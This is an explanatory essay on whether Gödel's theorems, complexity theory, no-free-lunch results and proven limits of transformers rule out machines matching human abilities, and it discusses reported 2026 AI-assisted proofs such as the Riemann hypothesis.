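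The logician Solomon Feferman (1995), in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, raised a different problem with the first step. He thought a machine listing theorems was a bad picture of how mathematicians work. They find proofs through guesswork, analogy and insight, even if a formal system can represent the finished result. This is a reason to doubt that minds work like formal systems, but it doesn't help Lucas, since a computer can also run a program that guesses and corrects itself.

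### Gödel's own conclusion

Gödel claimed less than Lucas or Penrose did. In a 1951 lecture, he argued that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, even in pure mathematics, or there are problems about whole numbers that no human mind could ever solve. This is because if the mind is equivalent to some consistent machine, neither can prove that machine's Gödel sentence, even though it is true. Gödel believed the first alternative, but he regarded it as established only that at least one of the two holds.

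Gödel thought either alternative would embarrass a materialist. Koellner, a philosopher of mathematics, quotes him as saying that the first pushes people towards "some vitalistic viewpoint". Gödel said that if people had invented mathematics, they would know all its properties, so the unsolvable problems in the second alternative suggest that mathematical facts exist independently of people. His premise is doubtful, because people invented chess and most of its properties are still unknown.

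In 2018 Koellner tested the disjunction by writing down explicit rules for truth, for what an idealised mind can know and for what a machine can prove. The disjunction follows from these rules, but neither of its alternatives does. Earlier theorems by William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson show that the rules are consistent even with a mind knowing that it is a machine, as long as it does not know which one. Penrose's second argument needs a notion of truth that also applies to sentences about truth itself. Koellner found that the argument still fails under rules for this broader notion, and that neither alternative can be proved or refuted from those rules.

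The debate is about an idealised mind that never dies, runs out of paper or makes mistakes, whereas Bengio was talking about what actual people can do. If Lucas were right, the only task the theorem guarantees a machine could not do would be to recognise the truth of its own Gödel sentence, which is not part of anyone's job.

### Non-computable physics in the brain

Penrose reasoned that if mathematical understanding is not computable, something in the physics of the brain must not be computable either. The known laws of physics seemed to offer nothing suitable, so he looked to the missing theory that would combine gravity with quantum mechanics. A quantum system can be in a superposition, a combination of two states at once. Penrose proposed that gravity makes a superposition collapse into one state after a time of about ħ/E, where ħ is a constant of quantum physics and E measures how much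 the two states differ in their arrangement of mass, so superpositions with larger differences collapse sooner. He suggested that the outcome follows a rule that no computer could work out, whereas in standard quantum mechanics it is random. With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, he proposed that this collapse happens in microtubules, tiny protein tubes that help cells keep their shape.

In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that superpositions in microtubules would last about 10⁻¹³ seconds, while neurons take a thousandth of a second or more to do anything. Hameroff and two colleagues changed some of the assumptions and got 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, which is still short. In 2020 a team working in an underground laboratory at Gran Sasso in Italy reported finding none of the faint radiation that the simplest model of gravitational collapse predicts, though Penrose's own version need not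 produce it. More favourably for Penrose, a 2024 study found that rats given a drug that binds to microtubules took about a minute longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic.

The rat study suggests that microtubules matter for anaesthesia, but not that they do anything quantum. Even a quantum process in the brain would be computable if it obeyed standard quantum mechanics. Penrose needs a new physical law that is not computable, and nobody has written one down. His main reason for expecting such a law is the argument from Gödel, so the proposed law can't provide independent support for that argument.

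More recently, *Reply to "Discussion on the Faizal-Krauss-Shabir-Marino Argument"* applies the reasoning of Lucas and Penrose to physical reality rather than the mind, and concludes that no purely algorithmic theory of everything can answer every physically meaningful question. Even if that is right, it would not stop a computer from simulating a brain. In John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, a computer can work out every next step exactly, yet no program can tell for every starting pattern whether it will eventually die out. The physical Church-Turing thesis requires only the step-by-step simulation.

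### A theorem about accuracy and trust

Two recent results bring Gödel's theorems closer to actual AI. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, proved that no AI system can have all three properties in the title. Under their strict definitions, a system is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may abstain. A group of people *trusts* it if they all assume it is accurate. It has *human-level reasoning* if it has an above-zero chance of solving any problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

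One of their proofs concerns a system A that reads computer programs and tries to say whether they always stop. As in the proof about the halting problem, someone writes a program Q that runs A on Q's own text and then does the opposite of what A answers. If A abstains, Q stops. An accurate A can therefore never say that Q always stops, so Q does stop. Anyone who trusts A can follow this short proof, but A cannot give the answer. (This version assumes that A always finishes and makes no random choices. The full proof removes both assumptions by having the program check records of A's runs.)

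The person's proof assumes that A is accurate. A second computer given the same assumption could write the same proof, so the advantage belongs to anyone other than A and has little to do with being human. If Q were changed to do the opposite of Ann's answer instead of A's, Ann could not answer correctly either, though her colleagues could. Panigrahy and Sharan say that, unlike Lucas and Penrose, they are not trying to separate human reasoning from AI in general. Their main theorem does not cover a machine that sometimes makes mistakes, as every mathematician does, but they prove a similar limit for systems whose stated probabilities match how often they are right.

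### Can a system verify its own consistency?

*Provability of Consistency* (Artemov, November 2026) challenges the Lucas-Penrose argument. Artemov accepts Gödel's second theorem but denies that Con(PA), the standard formula for the consistency of Peano arithmetic, means only that the system is consistent. The axioms of Peano arithmetic also fit number systems that contain extra, infinitely large elements. In some of these systems, an extra element counts as "the number of a proof" that 0=1, though it corresponds to no real proof. Con(PA) rules out such elements as well as real proofs of 0=1, so it is a stronger claim than consistency.

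Artemov replaces the formula with an endless series of statements: 0 is not the number of a proof that 0=1, 1 is not the number of such a proof, and so on. He proves the series with a *selector proof*, which has two parts. One is a computable procedure that takes any number n and produces a proof, in Peano arithmetic, of the nth statement. The other is a single proof, also in Peano arithmetic, that the procedure always works. Given a supposed proof of 0=1, the procedure finds how complex the proof's formulas get. Peano arithmetic can define truth for formulas up to any fixed complexity, though not for all its formulas at once. By the definition for that complexity, every line of the supposed proof is true and 0=1 is not, so 0=1 cannot be its last line.

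Artemov concludes that a machine has no blind spot about its own consistency, which undercuts the standard Lucas-Penrose argument. His objection works against the claim that a machine cannot check its own reasoning at all. But Lucas needed only one true sentence that the machine cannot prove, and Artemov agrees that Con(PA) is still such a sentence if Peano arithmetic is consistent.

How much reassurance a selector proof gives is also disputable. Artemov describes a trivial procedure that meets the formal definition. If n is not the number of a proof that 0=1, a direct calculation shows this. If it is, the system is inconsistent and can prove anything, including that n is not the number of such a proof. This procedure works equally well for an inconsistent system, so it is no evidence of consistency. Artemov excludes it by requiring a selector procedure to come from a sound informal argument,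 and replies that logicians also rely on informal judgement when they take Con(PA) to express consistency. His reply seems fair, but it means the formal proof alone does not settle the matter.

### What AI proved in 2026

Machines began to prove many mathematical results while logicians were debating what machines could never prove. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that an AI model from OpenAI disproved a well-known geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős about points a fixed distance apart in May, and that in September OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In October OpenAI released hundreds of results at once. Williams gives the number as 706, while *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) gives 377 and cites a report that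 most of them came from a single prompt.

On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, implies that prime numbers never stray too far from the pattern mathematicians expect (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A written version runs to 60,000 pages, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

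Confirming the proof took a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports four checks. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in the code matches that statement exactly, and several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Using different checkers mattered because AI models had found a number of bugs in such programs earlier in the year (Breitner, *Riemann con leche*, 2026).

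Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, but that guarantee assumes that set theory is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, set theory cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. The mathematicians who certified the result assumed its consistency, as a machine would have to, and did not claim any further insight that it holds.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from Alpöge's announcement of the proof. Alpöge says that he directed the two of them to combine two ideas from a simplified problem, and that he found the right setting for those ideas in the real one. Near the end, he says, Claude "far outpaced" him. He gives the example of an older proof of a related result, which relies on counting how many times a function vanishes at a point. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart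 to this, so Alpöge and Claude replaced it with a long chain of constructions called theta lifts, and Claude suggested how long the chain should be.

*Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (Marcus, 2026) argues that current AI could not have produced the proof without months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* also says the proof seems to have needed its human guide, unlike other recent AI results. In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage first compared Alpöge to someone taking a book off a library shelf, then agreed with a critic that this understated Alpöge's part, and admitted not knowing how to judge it.

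The Riemann proof is therefore the best evidence of how deep AI's mathematics can go, while the October results better show what it can do with little help. Together they count heavily against the idea that finding deep proofs takes a non-mechanical faculty. According to Williams, the mathematician Terence Tao said in March that proving the Riemann hypothesis would almost certainly take a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. People attribute this kind of work to insight, but Claude did a large part of it by computation on digital computers.

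Someone who agrees with Penrose could answer that the insight came from Alpöge, or from the human proofs that the models learned from. The first answer does not explain results that came from a single prompt. On the second, the mathematician Tim Gowers observed that OpenAI's model used some highly non-trivial human mathematics to disprove Erdős's conjecture, but Quanta Magazine quotes him as saying that no human should get credit for the solution itself. Human mathematicians also build on other people's work. Whether a proof that nobody yet understands is fully a proof is a separate question about the purpose of mathematics.

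None of this decides Lucas's argument, which is about what a fixed system can prove at all. The Riemann hypothesis could have been a test case. It amounts to the claim that a program that searches for a counterexample, and stops if it finds one, will run forever. Until November, as far as anyone knew, it might have been true but unprovable from the usual axioms. It turned out to have a proof in Lean. A program that listed every possible Lean proof in order of length would eventually have reached one, though not in the lifetime of the universe, so Gödel's theorems never prevented a machine from proving the hypothesis.

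To revive the argument, someone would need to find a truth that people can establish but no machine can. Nobody has found one among Gödel sentences. Gerhard Gentzen proved in 1936 that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which also proves its Gödel sentence. His proof used a principle that Peano arithmetic lacks, but a computer can use that principle too.

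## Is it computationally impossible to learn human abilities from data?

Trying every possible Lean proof in turn would eventually prove the Riemann hypothesis, if a proof exists, but it would take hopelessly long. Similarly, even if a program with human abilities exists, learning it from data might take more time than anyone will ever have.

### Exponential growth and reductions

Suppose a couple wants to seat their wedding guests at three large tables so that no two guests who have quarrelled share a table. The obvious method is to try every arrangement. Each guest can sit at any of three tables, so n guests have 3^n possible arrangements. Ten guests have 59,049, which a computer can check in an instant. Sixty guests have about 4 × 10^28, and a computer checking a billion a second would need more than a trillion years. Faster methods exist, but the number of steps in every known method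 still grows exponentially with the number of guests in the hardest cases.

With two tables the problem is easy. You seat one guest at the first table, everyone that guest has quarrelled with at the second, everyone those people have quarrelled with at the first, and so on. If some guests are left over, you start again with one of them. Either everyone gets a seat or someone has to be at both tables, in which case no arrangement works. Sixty guests form only 1,770 pairs, so this takes very little time. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³.

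The three-table problem is *NP-hard*, which means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved this conjecture, known as P ≠ NP. Most claims that a problem is intractable therefore depend on it or on a similar conjecture.

Researchers usually show that a new problem is hard with a *reduction*, which turns any case of a known hard problem into a case of the new one. For example, the known hard problem of seating wedding guests at three tables so that no two who have quarrelled sit together can be reduced to fitting a school's exams into three time slots so that no pupil has two at once. Each guest becomes an exam, and each quarrel becomes a pupil who takes both guests' exams. The time slots correspond to tables, so a timetable without clashes gives a seating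 plan without quarrels. A fast method for every timetable would therefore also solve every wedding quickly, so timetabling is at least as hard as seating the guests.

But the invented schools may look nothing like real ones. If pupils at an actual school mostly choose from a few standard combinations of subjects, its timetable may be easy to work out every year. The reduction shows only that no fast method works for every conceivable school.

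### The Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, used a reduction to argue that nobody can feasibly create human-level AI by machine learning. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Ingenia can draw examples of human behaviour at will. Each one pairs a situation s with a behaviour b that a person might show in it, both written as strings of 0s and 1s. The examples contain no errors, and Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The goal is a program A, no longer than some limit K, that meets this standard:

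Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set of those a person might show in situation s, and n is the length of the situation's description. The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction is the probability that a behaviour picked at random would be human-like, and ε(n) is the margin by which the program has to exceed this. The margin can shrink as the descriptions get longer, but no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. If two out of eight possible behaviours are human-like, n is 100 and the margin is 1/n², the program has to be human-like only 25.01 percent of the time. Ingenia's method can fail on most attempts, provided its chance of success doesn't shrink too fast either.

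Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning, and their Ingenia theorem states that it is intractable. The proof starts from another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a set of samples (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit. The task is to determine which of two things is true, given a promise that one of them is. Either some efficient program of length at most k always predicts y from x, or no program of length at most k predicts it with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^c), where c is a constant between 0 and 1. If n is 10,000 and c is 1/2, the second term is less than 10^-30, so in the second case the best program is practically no better than tossing a coin. A 2022 proof by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara implies that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable.

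Suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method. We could treat x as the situation and y as the behaviour, run the method on the samples, and test the resulting program on fresh samples. We could repeat this many times and keep the best program. If that program did clearly better than chance, a perfect predictor must exist, and if it didn't, there is almost certainly none. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so Ingenia has no such method.

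Van Rooij and colleagues assume that thinking is a form of computation, and they think cognitive scientists should keep using that idea. The assumption guarantees that the program Ingenia wants exists. The difficulty is entirely in finding it, and their result holds even if the program would run quickly once found.

They conclude that anything engineers build in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even one broad capacity such as language or reasoning. They call existing systems "decoys" that seem human-like only until someone tests them rigorously. They also argue that building the capacities one by one wouldn't help, because if engineers could build and combine the parts quickly, they would have a fast method for building the whole, which the theorem rules out.

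This is hard to reconcile with existing systems, because the theorem's standard is so low. A random string of letters is almost never a sensible reply to a question, and a chatbot's reply usually is, so chatbots beat chance by a huge margin in ordinary conversation. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that intractability is about how quickly a problem gets harder as situations become more complex, and that learned systems must fail once situations are complex enough. But they also claim that existing systems already miss the standard, and the theorem doesn't give an input length at which failure has to begin.

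### Human behaviour or any behaviour?

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy points out a more basic problem, which is that van Rooij and colleagues use D for two different things. When they introduce the problem, D is the distribution of human behaviour, meaning how often each pairing of situation and behaviour occurs. In the proof, D can be any distribution from which a computer can quickly draw samples, including the ones in Perfect-vs-Chance. A learning method might work well on human behaviour but fail on those distributions. It then couldn't be used to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and the proof would not reach its contradiction.

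The proof is sound if Ingenia's method has to work for every such distribution, as the paper's appendix requires. But then the theorem is that no fast method can learn every quickly computable function from examples. Computer scientists have known this since Leslie Valiant's 1984 work on learning, and it involves no assumptions about people.

Guerzhoy also shows that the same reasoning would rule out things machines can already learn to do. The proof doesn't depend on the data describing human behaviour, so one could replace them with the labelled pictures in ImageNet and conclude that no program can feasibly learn to classify those pictures. But Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network to do it in 2012. Guerzhoy adds that the argument would make even an easier task intractable, that of telling pictures with an average brightness below 128, on a scale from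 0 to 255, from brighter ones.

The underlying mistake is to infer that a structured case is hard because the worst cases are. Guerzhoy compares this with SAT, the problem of deciding whether each statement in a list can be made true or false so that a set of conditions is satisfied. SAT is NP-hard in general, but there is a fast method when no condition involves more than two statements, much as there is for weddings with two tables. Human behaviour also has a lot of structure. For instance, people playing chess nearly always follow the rules, which excludes most of the moves that an arbitrary distribution could contain.

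*10 quick takes about AGI* argues more broadly that complexity theory is mostly about solving every case of a problem as its size grows without limit. A couple seating sixty wedding guests, by contrast, needs a plan for only one wedding and may be able to accept one awkward pair. *Complexity no Bar to AI* adds that a solution only slightly better than a rival's can bring a disproportionate advantage.

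Van Rooij and colleagues say that Ingenia's ideal conditions make their result a lower bound on the difficulty of the real problem, since real engineers face messier and therefore harder conditions. Guerzhoy replies that they made the problem easier in some ways, such as by assuming perfect data, but harder in another, by requiring success on every distribution. Without a proof that the simplifications outweigh this added requirement, they haven't established a lower bound.

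This objection seems decisive against the proof. *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem, published Guerzhoy's rebuttal in 2026. The closest thing to a defence is a point van Rooij had made earlier on social media, which Guerzhoy discusses, that the proof allows only distributions a computer can sample quickly. But that still allows a source that produces ungrammatical strings no person would ever write. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by members of the original team, repeats that the theorem makes human-level AI through machine learning infeasible, and predicts that the sun will die first. Its main text doesn't address Guerzhoy's objection.

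### What a repaired proof would need

Guerzhoy does not claim that human behaviour is easy to learn, and he agrees that nobody has proved AGI inevitable. A valid proof that human behaviour is computationally impossible to learn from data might still be possible. It would first need to define human-like behaviour mathematically, because one cannot reduce a precise problem to a vague one, and then show that learning this particular behaviour is hard.

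One possible approach is to find a part of human behaviour that is provably unlearnable. People can follow algorithms, and some algorithms produce outputs that nobody can feasibly predict from examples. Someone could, for instance, encrypt messages by hand using a one-time pad, a secret list of random numbers used only once. No program could learn to predict the encrypted messages without seeing the pad, but no other person could either, and a machine that had the pad could easily do the encryption. Guerzhoy therefore thinks the unlearnable behaviour would have to be interesting in its own right, rather than hard to learn only because someone withheld the relevant information.

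He also doubts that people can carry out arbitrary algorithms in their heads, since their working memory is small. They use pen and paper, and the learning problem may become much easier if the training data include the written steps, or trivial if the data include a computer program for the algorithm.

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) adds an argument from evolution. If producing creatures with human-level language is intractable, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. Guerzhoy finds the first easier to believe. The argument doesn't refute the Ingenia theorem, because evolution did not learn from samples of human behaviour. Like Chalmers's argument from evolution, it also can't rule out that human-level minds evolved by luck. But it does count against the broader claim that creating such minds is intractable by any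 means.

Children are a better example because luck cannot explain their learning. Billions of them have learned to talk and behave like the people around them, mostly from examples, within a few years. If thinking is computation, as van Rooij and colleagues assume, a child's brain runs a learning method that is fast enough to do this. Evolution has prepared children to learn some things more easily than others, but nothing prevents a machine from starting with such an advantage as well.

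### No free lunch, and how learners avoid paying for it

A learner's *inductive bias* is its built-in preference for some patterns over others that fit the same data. The *no-free-lunch theorems* show why every learner needs one. Every learning method does equally well on cases it has not yet seen when its performance is averaged over all possible functions. David Wolpert proved the best-known versions in the 1990s, some of them with William Macready.

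A lamp with two switches illustrates this. The switches have four settings, and the lamp can be on or off in each, so there are 2^4 = 16 possible wirings. Suppose a learner sees that the lamp is on when both switches are up and off when only one is, and has to guess what happens when both are down. Two of the sixteen wirings fit these observations. The lamp is on in one and off in the other, so either guess is right half the time. The same is true whichever three settings the learner sees and whatever the lamp does in them. Averaged over all sixteen wirings, any method of guessing the fourth setting, however sophisticated, is right 50 percent of the time, the same as flipping a coin.

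Now suppose the learner assumes that the lamp works like a staircase light, where flipping either switch always changes it. Only two wirings have this property, so the learner can identify the right one after seeing the lamp in a single setting, then predict the other three settings. The theorem no longer applies because the learner has ruled out the other fourteen wirings by assumption. A bias like this helps only when it matches the world. If the lamp actually needs both switches up, the learner will wrongly expect it to be on when both are down.

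Real data are nothing like a random choice from all possible functions. There are 2^10,000 black-and-white pictures with 100 rows of 100 dots, and nearly all of them look like static. The network that succeeded on ImageNet in 2012 was convolutional, which means it detects the same small patterns anywhere in a picture. This design assumes that nearby dots belong together and that a cat is still a cat when it moves to the left. These assumptions are very useful for learning from photographs, though they wouldn't help with static.

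Guerzhoy allows that nobody may ever find biases good enough for general machine intelligence. Evolution shows that some exist, and they must be fairly compact. The human genome has about three billion letters from an alphabet of four, so it holds less than a gigabyte, although it needs a living cell and a body to do anything. A blind search through all genomes of that length would still be hopeless, but engineers can study brains, keep what works, and use one learning system to help design the next.

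### Does general intelligence exist?

If no learner is good at everything, the word "general" in "artificial general intelligence" needs some explanation. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that the term has no meaning until someone specifies a set of tasks, how often each task comes up, how to score performance, and what resources the system may use. Among other requirements, a general system must reach a given score on all but a small fraction of the tasks it meets. A system that does nearly all office work well but can't fix a pipe might pass if most of the tasks are office work, and fail if half are plumbing.

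From this, Majumdar concludes that unqualified claims about AGI are undefined rather than false. He also argues that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can make a general system fail the definition. His proof doesn't support this, because it relies on a change larger than δ. Suppose a system is allowed to fail 10 percent of its tasks and currently fails 2 percent. To disqualify it, someone would have to replace more than 8 percent of the tasks with ones it always fails.

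Majumdar's demand for a definition is reasonable, and one can meet it well enough to test Bengio's claim. The tasks could be those that people now do for pay, weighted by hours worked. Employers could judge the results, and the machine could get the same time and tools as a worker. Others would choose different tasks, perhaps giving more weight to friendship and less to accounting. The choice affects whether a given machine qualifies, but it is no reason to think that no machine could.

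In December 2025, Yann LeCun said that general intelligence does not exist, because human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to people who can't imagine the problems they can't solve. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that, by the no-free-lunch theorem, any finite system must specialise to some extent, but argued that brains and today's large AI models could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. LeCun answered that they mostly disagreed about vocabulary, since he objected to using "general" to mean "human-level".

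LeCun backed this up with a calculation. Suppose the eye sends the brain a million signals, each on or off, and a visual task consists of answering yes or no to each possible pattern. There are 2^(2^1,000,000) such tasks. If a brain has 10^14 synapses and each takes 32 bits to describe, there are at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) different brains. Even if each brain did a different task, they would cover a vanishingly small share of these tasks.

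The calculation is right, and it makes Bengio's claim easier to defend. Nearly all those tasks are lists of answers with no pattern, which nobody could learn or would want to. People can do only the tiny fraction that a brain of limited size can learn in one lifetime. A machine that could do any task at all would also have to solve the halting problem and solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, and humans are not known to be able to do either.

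## Are the proven limits of language models limits of all machines?

The no-free-lunch theorems apply to every learner, human or artificial, but other theorems are about language models in particular. Whether such a theorem counts against Bengio's claim depends on what it assumes, whether some change to the machine would remove the limit it proves, and whether people have the same limit.

### How a transformer produces text

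Nearly all large language models are *transformers*, a type of neural network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position, and passes the vectors through a fixed number of layers.

In each layer, a step called *attention* lets every position take in information from earlier ones. The layer computes a query q, a key k and a value v for each position from its current vector. To update position i, it gives each position j up to i a weight proportional to exp(q_i · k_j / √d), where d is the number of entries in each key, and takes the weighted sum of the values. For example, in "Marie lost her keys", the vector for "her" might take in a lot from "Marie". A small network then transforms each vector separately.

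After the last layer, the model uses the final position's vector to compute a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and runs the whole model again on the longer text.

Each run of the network, or pass, goes through the same number of layers whether the text has ten words or ten thousand, so a longer text adds more parallel work but no more sequential steps. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the theorems that follow from this.

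### Five balls and a thousand swaps

Suppose five cups in a row hide balls A, B, C, D and E, in that order. Someone swaps the balls in the first and third cups, then the third and fifth, then the second and fourth. The order changes from ABCDE to CBADE, then CBEDA, then CDEBA, so A ends up in the fifth cup. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) use this kind of puzzle to show what a transformer cannot do in one pass if the list of swaps can be any length.

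A light switch is an easier case. To know whether a lamp is on after a thousand presses, you only need to check whether the number of presses is even, and a network can count them all at once. The result of a series of swaps depends on their order, so counting them isn't enough. A network can save stages by combining neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. A thousand swaps take ten rounds and a million take twenty. The number of rounds grows with the number of swaps, so a network with a fixed number of layers will have too few for a long enough sequence, unless there is a faster method.

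There is probably no conceptual barrier to building machines that can do virtually anything humans can do. A transformer that answers in one pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, assuming that the precision of its numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. These are the problems that circuits can solve in a fixed number of stages, with a number of components that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Tracking five objects is among the hardest problems in a class called NC¹. As *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains, one can convert any other tracking task in NC¹ into this one. Most experts believe that at least one problem in NC¹ lies outside TC⁰, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, tracking five objects also lies outside TC⁰.

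We can also conclude little from the theorem about lists of realistic length. If each round of combining took four layers, a network with a hundred layers could do 25 rounds, enough for 33 million swaps. But training may not find the right weights. In experiments by Merrill and colleagues, transformers with a fixed number of layers did not learn to track rearrangements of five objects. A recurrent network, an older design that updates a running memory after each item, learned to do it with a single layer. So the limit applies only to some neural network designs.

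People also struggle when they have to do this in their heads. Pailian, Carey and colleagues (2020), in *Age and Species Comparisons of Visual Mental Manipulation Ability*, hid coloured pompoms under two to four cups and swapped pairs of cups up to four times. The 21 adults had to say two digits aloud during each trial, which made it hard to talk themselves through the swaps. They were right more than 96 percent of the time when nothing moved, but their accuracy fell steadily with each added swap. A grey parrot called Griffin did about as well in 12 of the 14 conditions. Brains have loops, as recurrent networks do, so the theorem about fixed depth doesn't apply to a person with enough time, but anyone who tried to follow a thousand swaps without a pencil would surely lose track.

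### Writing out the steps

A model can get around the limit as a person with a pencil would, by writing down the order of the balls after each swap. To write "CBEDA", it needs only the previous line, "CBADE", and the next swap. Each line takes a fixed amount of work, and the model can read the result on its next pass. Researchers call this *chain of thought*, and most modern language models use some form of it.

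Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much writing out steps helps in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the model gains little. If the number grows in proportion to the length, the model can track the five balls, or anything else with a fixed number of possible states. If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, the model can solve exactly the problems that computer scientists call tractable. Their proofs of these gains assume an idealised form of attention and a small change to how the network rescales its numbers.

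Kolaitis and Sengupta report a later proof that a transformer with standard attention can simulate any Turing machine if the number of steps is unlimited. The written text replaces the machine's tape. At each step, the model records the machine's state, the symbol the machine writes and which way the head moves. To read the current square, the model adds up the moves so far to get the head's position, finds the last step when the head was there, and looks up the symbol written at that step. A real model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, just as a laptop has limited memory.

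These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, studied whether a model that learns from short chains of thought will continue correctly in longer ones. In an idealised version of training, with a fixed vocabulary and standard position encodings, they could guarantee success on longer problems only for problems in TC⁰, so the benefit of writing out steps disappears. The difficulty is finding the latest entry about one item among many similar entries.

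Their remedy was to give every position its own marker token and have the model record each change instead of each value, so that it could work out the current value by counting changes. If the supply of markers grows with the problem, the guarantee extends to everything a Turing machine can compute. They also trained small transformers on sequences of up to 30 items and tested them on sequences of up to 60. On the five-object task, models with markers alone stayed accurate up to 1.7 times the training length, and models that also recorded changes did better. A model that can run code can solve the problem more simply, with a few lines of Python that track any number of swaps.

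### Does a language model have to make things up?

Language models sometimes confidently state falsehoods, which researchers call *hallucination*. According to several theorems, some hallucination is unavoidable, but their definitions of the term differ.

*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) summarises a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that every model must hallucinate, where a hallucination is any difference between a model's output and the correct output. If all possible models are put in a numbered list, one can define a task whose correct answer to the first question differs from the first model's answer, whose correct answer to the second differs from the second model's, and so on. Every model then gets at least one question wrong. Like the Ingenia theorem, the proof relies on tasks that someone could construct to defeat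 the learner. If human thinking is computable, someone could construct a task that defeats every person in the same way. The definition also counts "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever an answer exists, which isn't what people normally mean by the word.

A result by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, also from 2024, is closer to the practical problem. It concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that nobody can work out from other facts. Suppose a fifth of the birthday mentions in the training text are of people whose birthday appears only once. By a standard statistical estimate, about a fifth of the mentions in similar new text will be of people whose birthday never appeared in training. A model that faithfully imitates such text will mention unfamiliar birthdays just as often. It will have to guess the dates, and nearly all of its guesses will be wrong.

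A person who had to produce the same mix of birthdays from memory would do no better. But the theorem assumes that the model must imitate the text, so it doesn't apply to a system that says "I don't know" when it is unsure or looks the date up in a register. A program that answers only from a list of verified facts and otherwise declines will never make anything up, but it won't be very useful. It is harder to build a system that declines only when it should. Karpowicz also cites a 2025 proof by Suzuki and colleagues that enough good training data can make hallucinations statistically negligible. This doesn't contradict the other results, because an error can be certain to happen somewhere and still be too rare to matter.

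Karpowicz's own theorem concerns four things one might want from an answer. The answer should truthfully report what the parts of the network hold, show no more confidence than those parts supply, draw on every relevant part, and be the best that the available knowledge allows. When the parts compete over the same fact, no way of combining them can achieve all four. One version of the proof treats the parts as bidders in an auction and uses a theorem from economics that no auction can always reward honest bidding, always reach the best outcome, and always balance its payments. The comparison is rather strained, since the parts of a network have no interests to protect by bidding dishonestly.

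Two other versions show that when a system combines probabilities, the result can be more confident than its sources. This extra confidence is sometimes justified. Suppose two independent witnesses are each right 80 percent of the time, and both say that a car stopped at a junction. If stopping and not stopping were equally likely beforehand, the chance that it stopped is 94 percent, compared with 80 percent based on one witness alone. Karpowicz accepts that an answer that is overconfident by this measure may be true, and says that the theorem does not prove that every model or every query must fail.

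Karpowicz gives the example of a model that knows two countries were discussing a trade agreement but not how the talks ended. It could invent a cut in tariffs, or it could say what it knows and admit that it doesn't know the outcome. Karpowicz objects that users may find the honest answer unsatisfying. A careful journalist with the same information would have to give the same answer, and would then go and find out. Karpowicz also proves that, under certain conditions, a system can check whether an answer stays within a body of outside evidence, though that evidence may be wrong, as a journalist's may be.

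### Watching and acting

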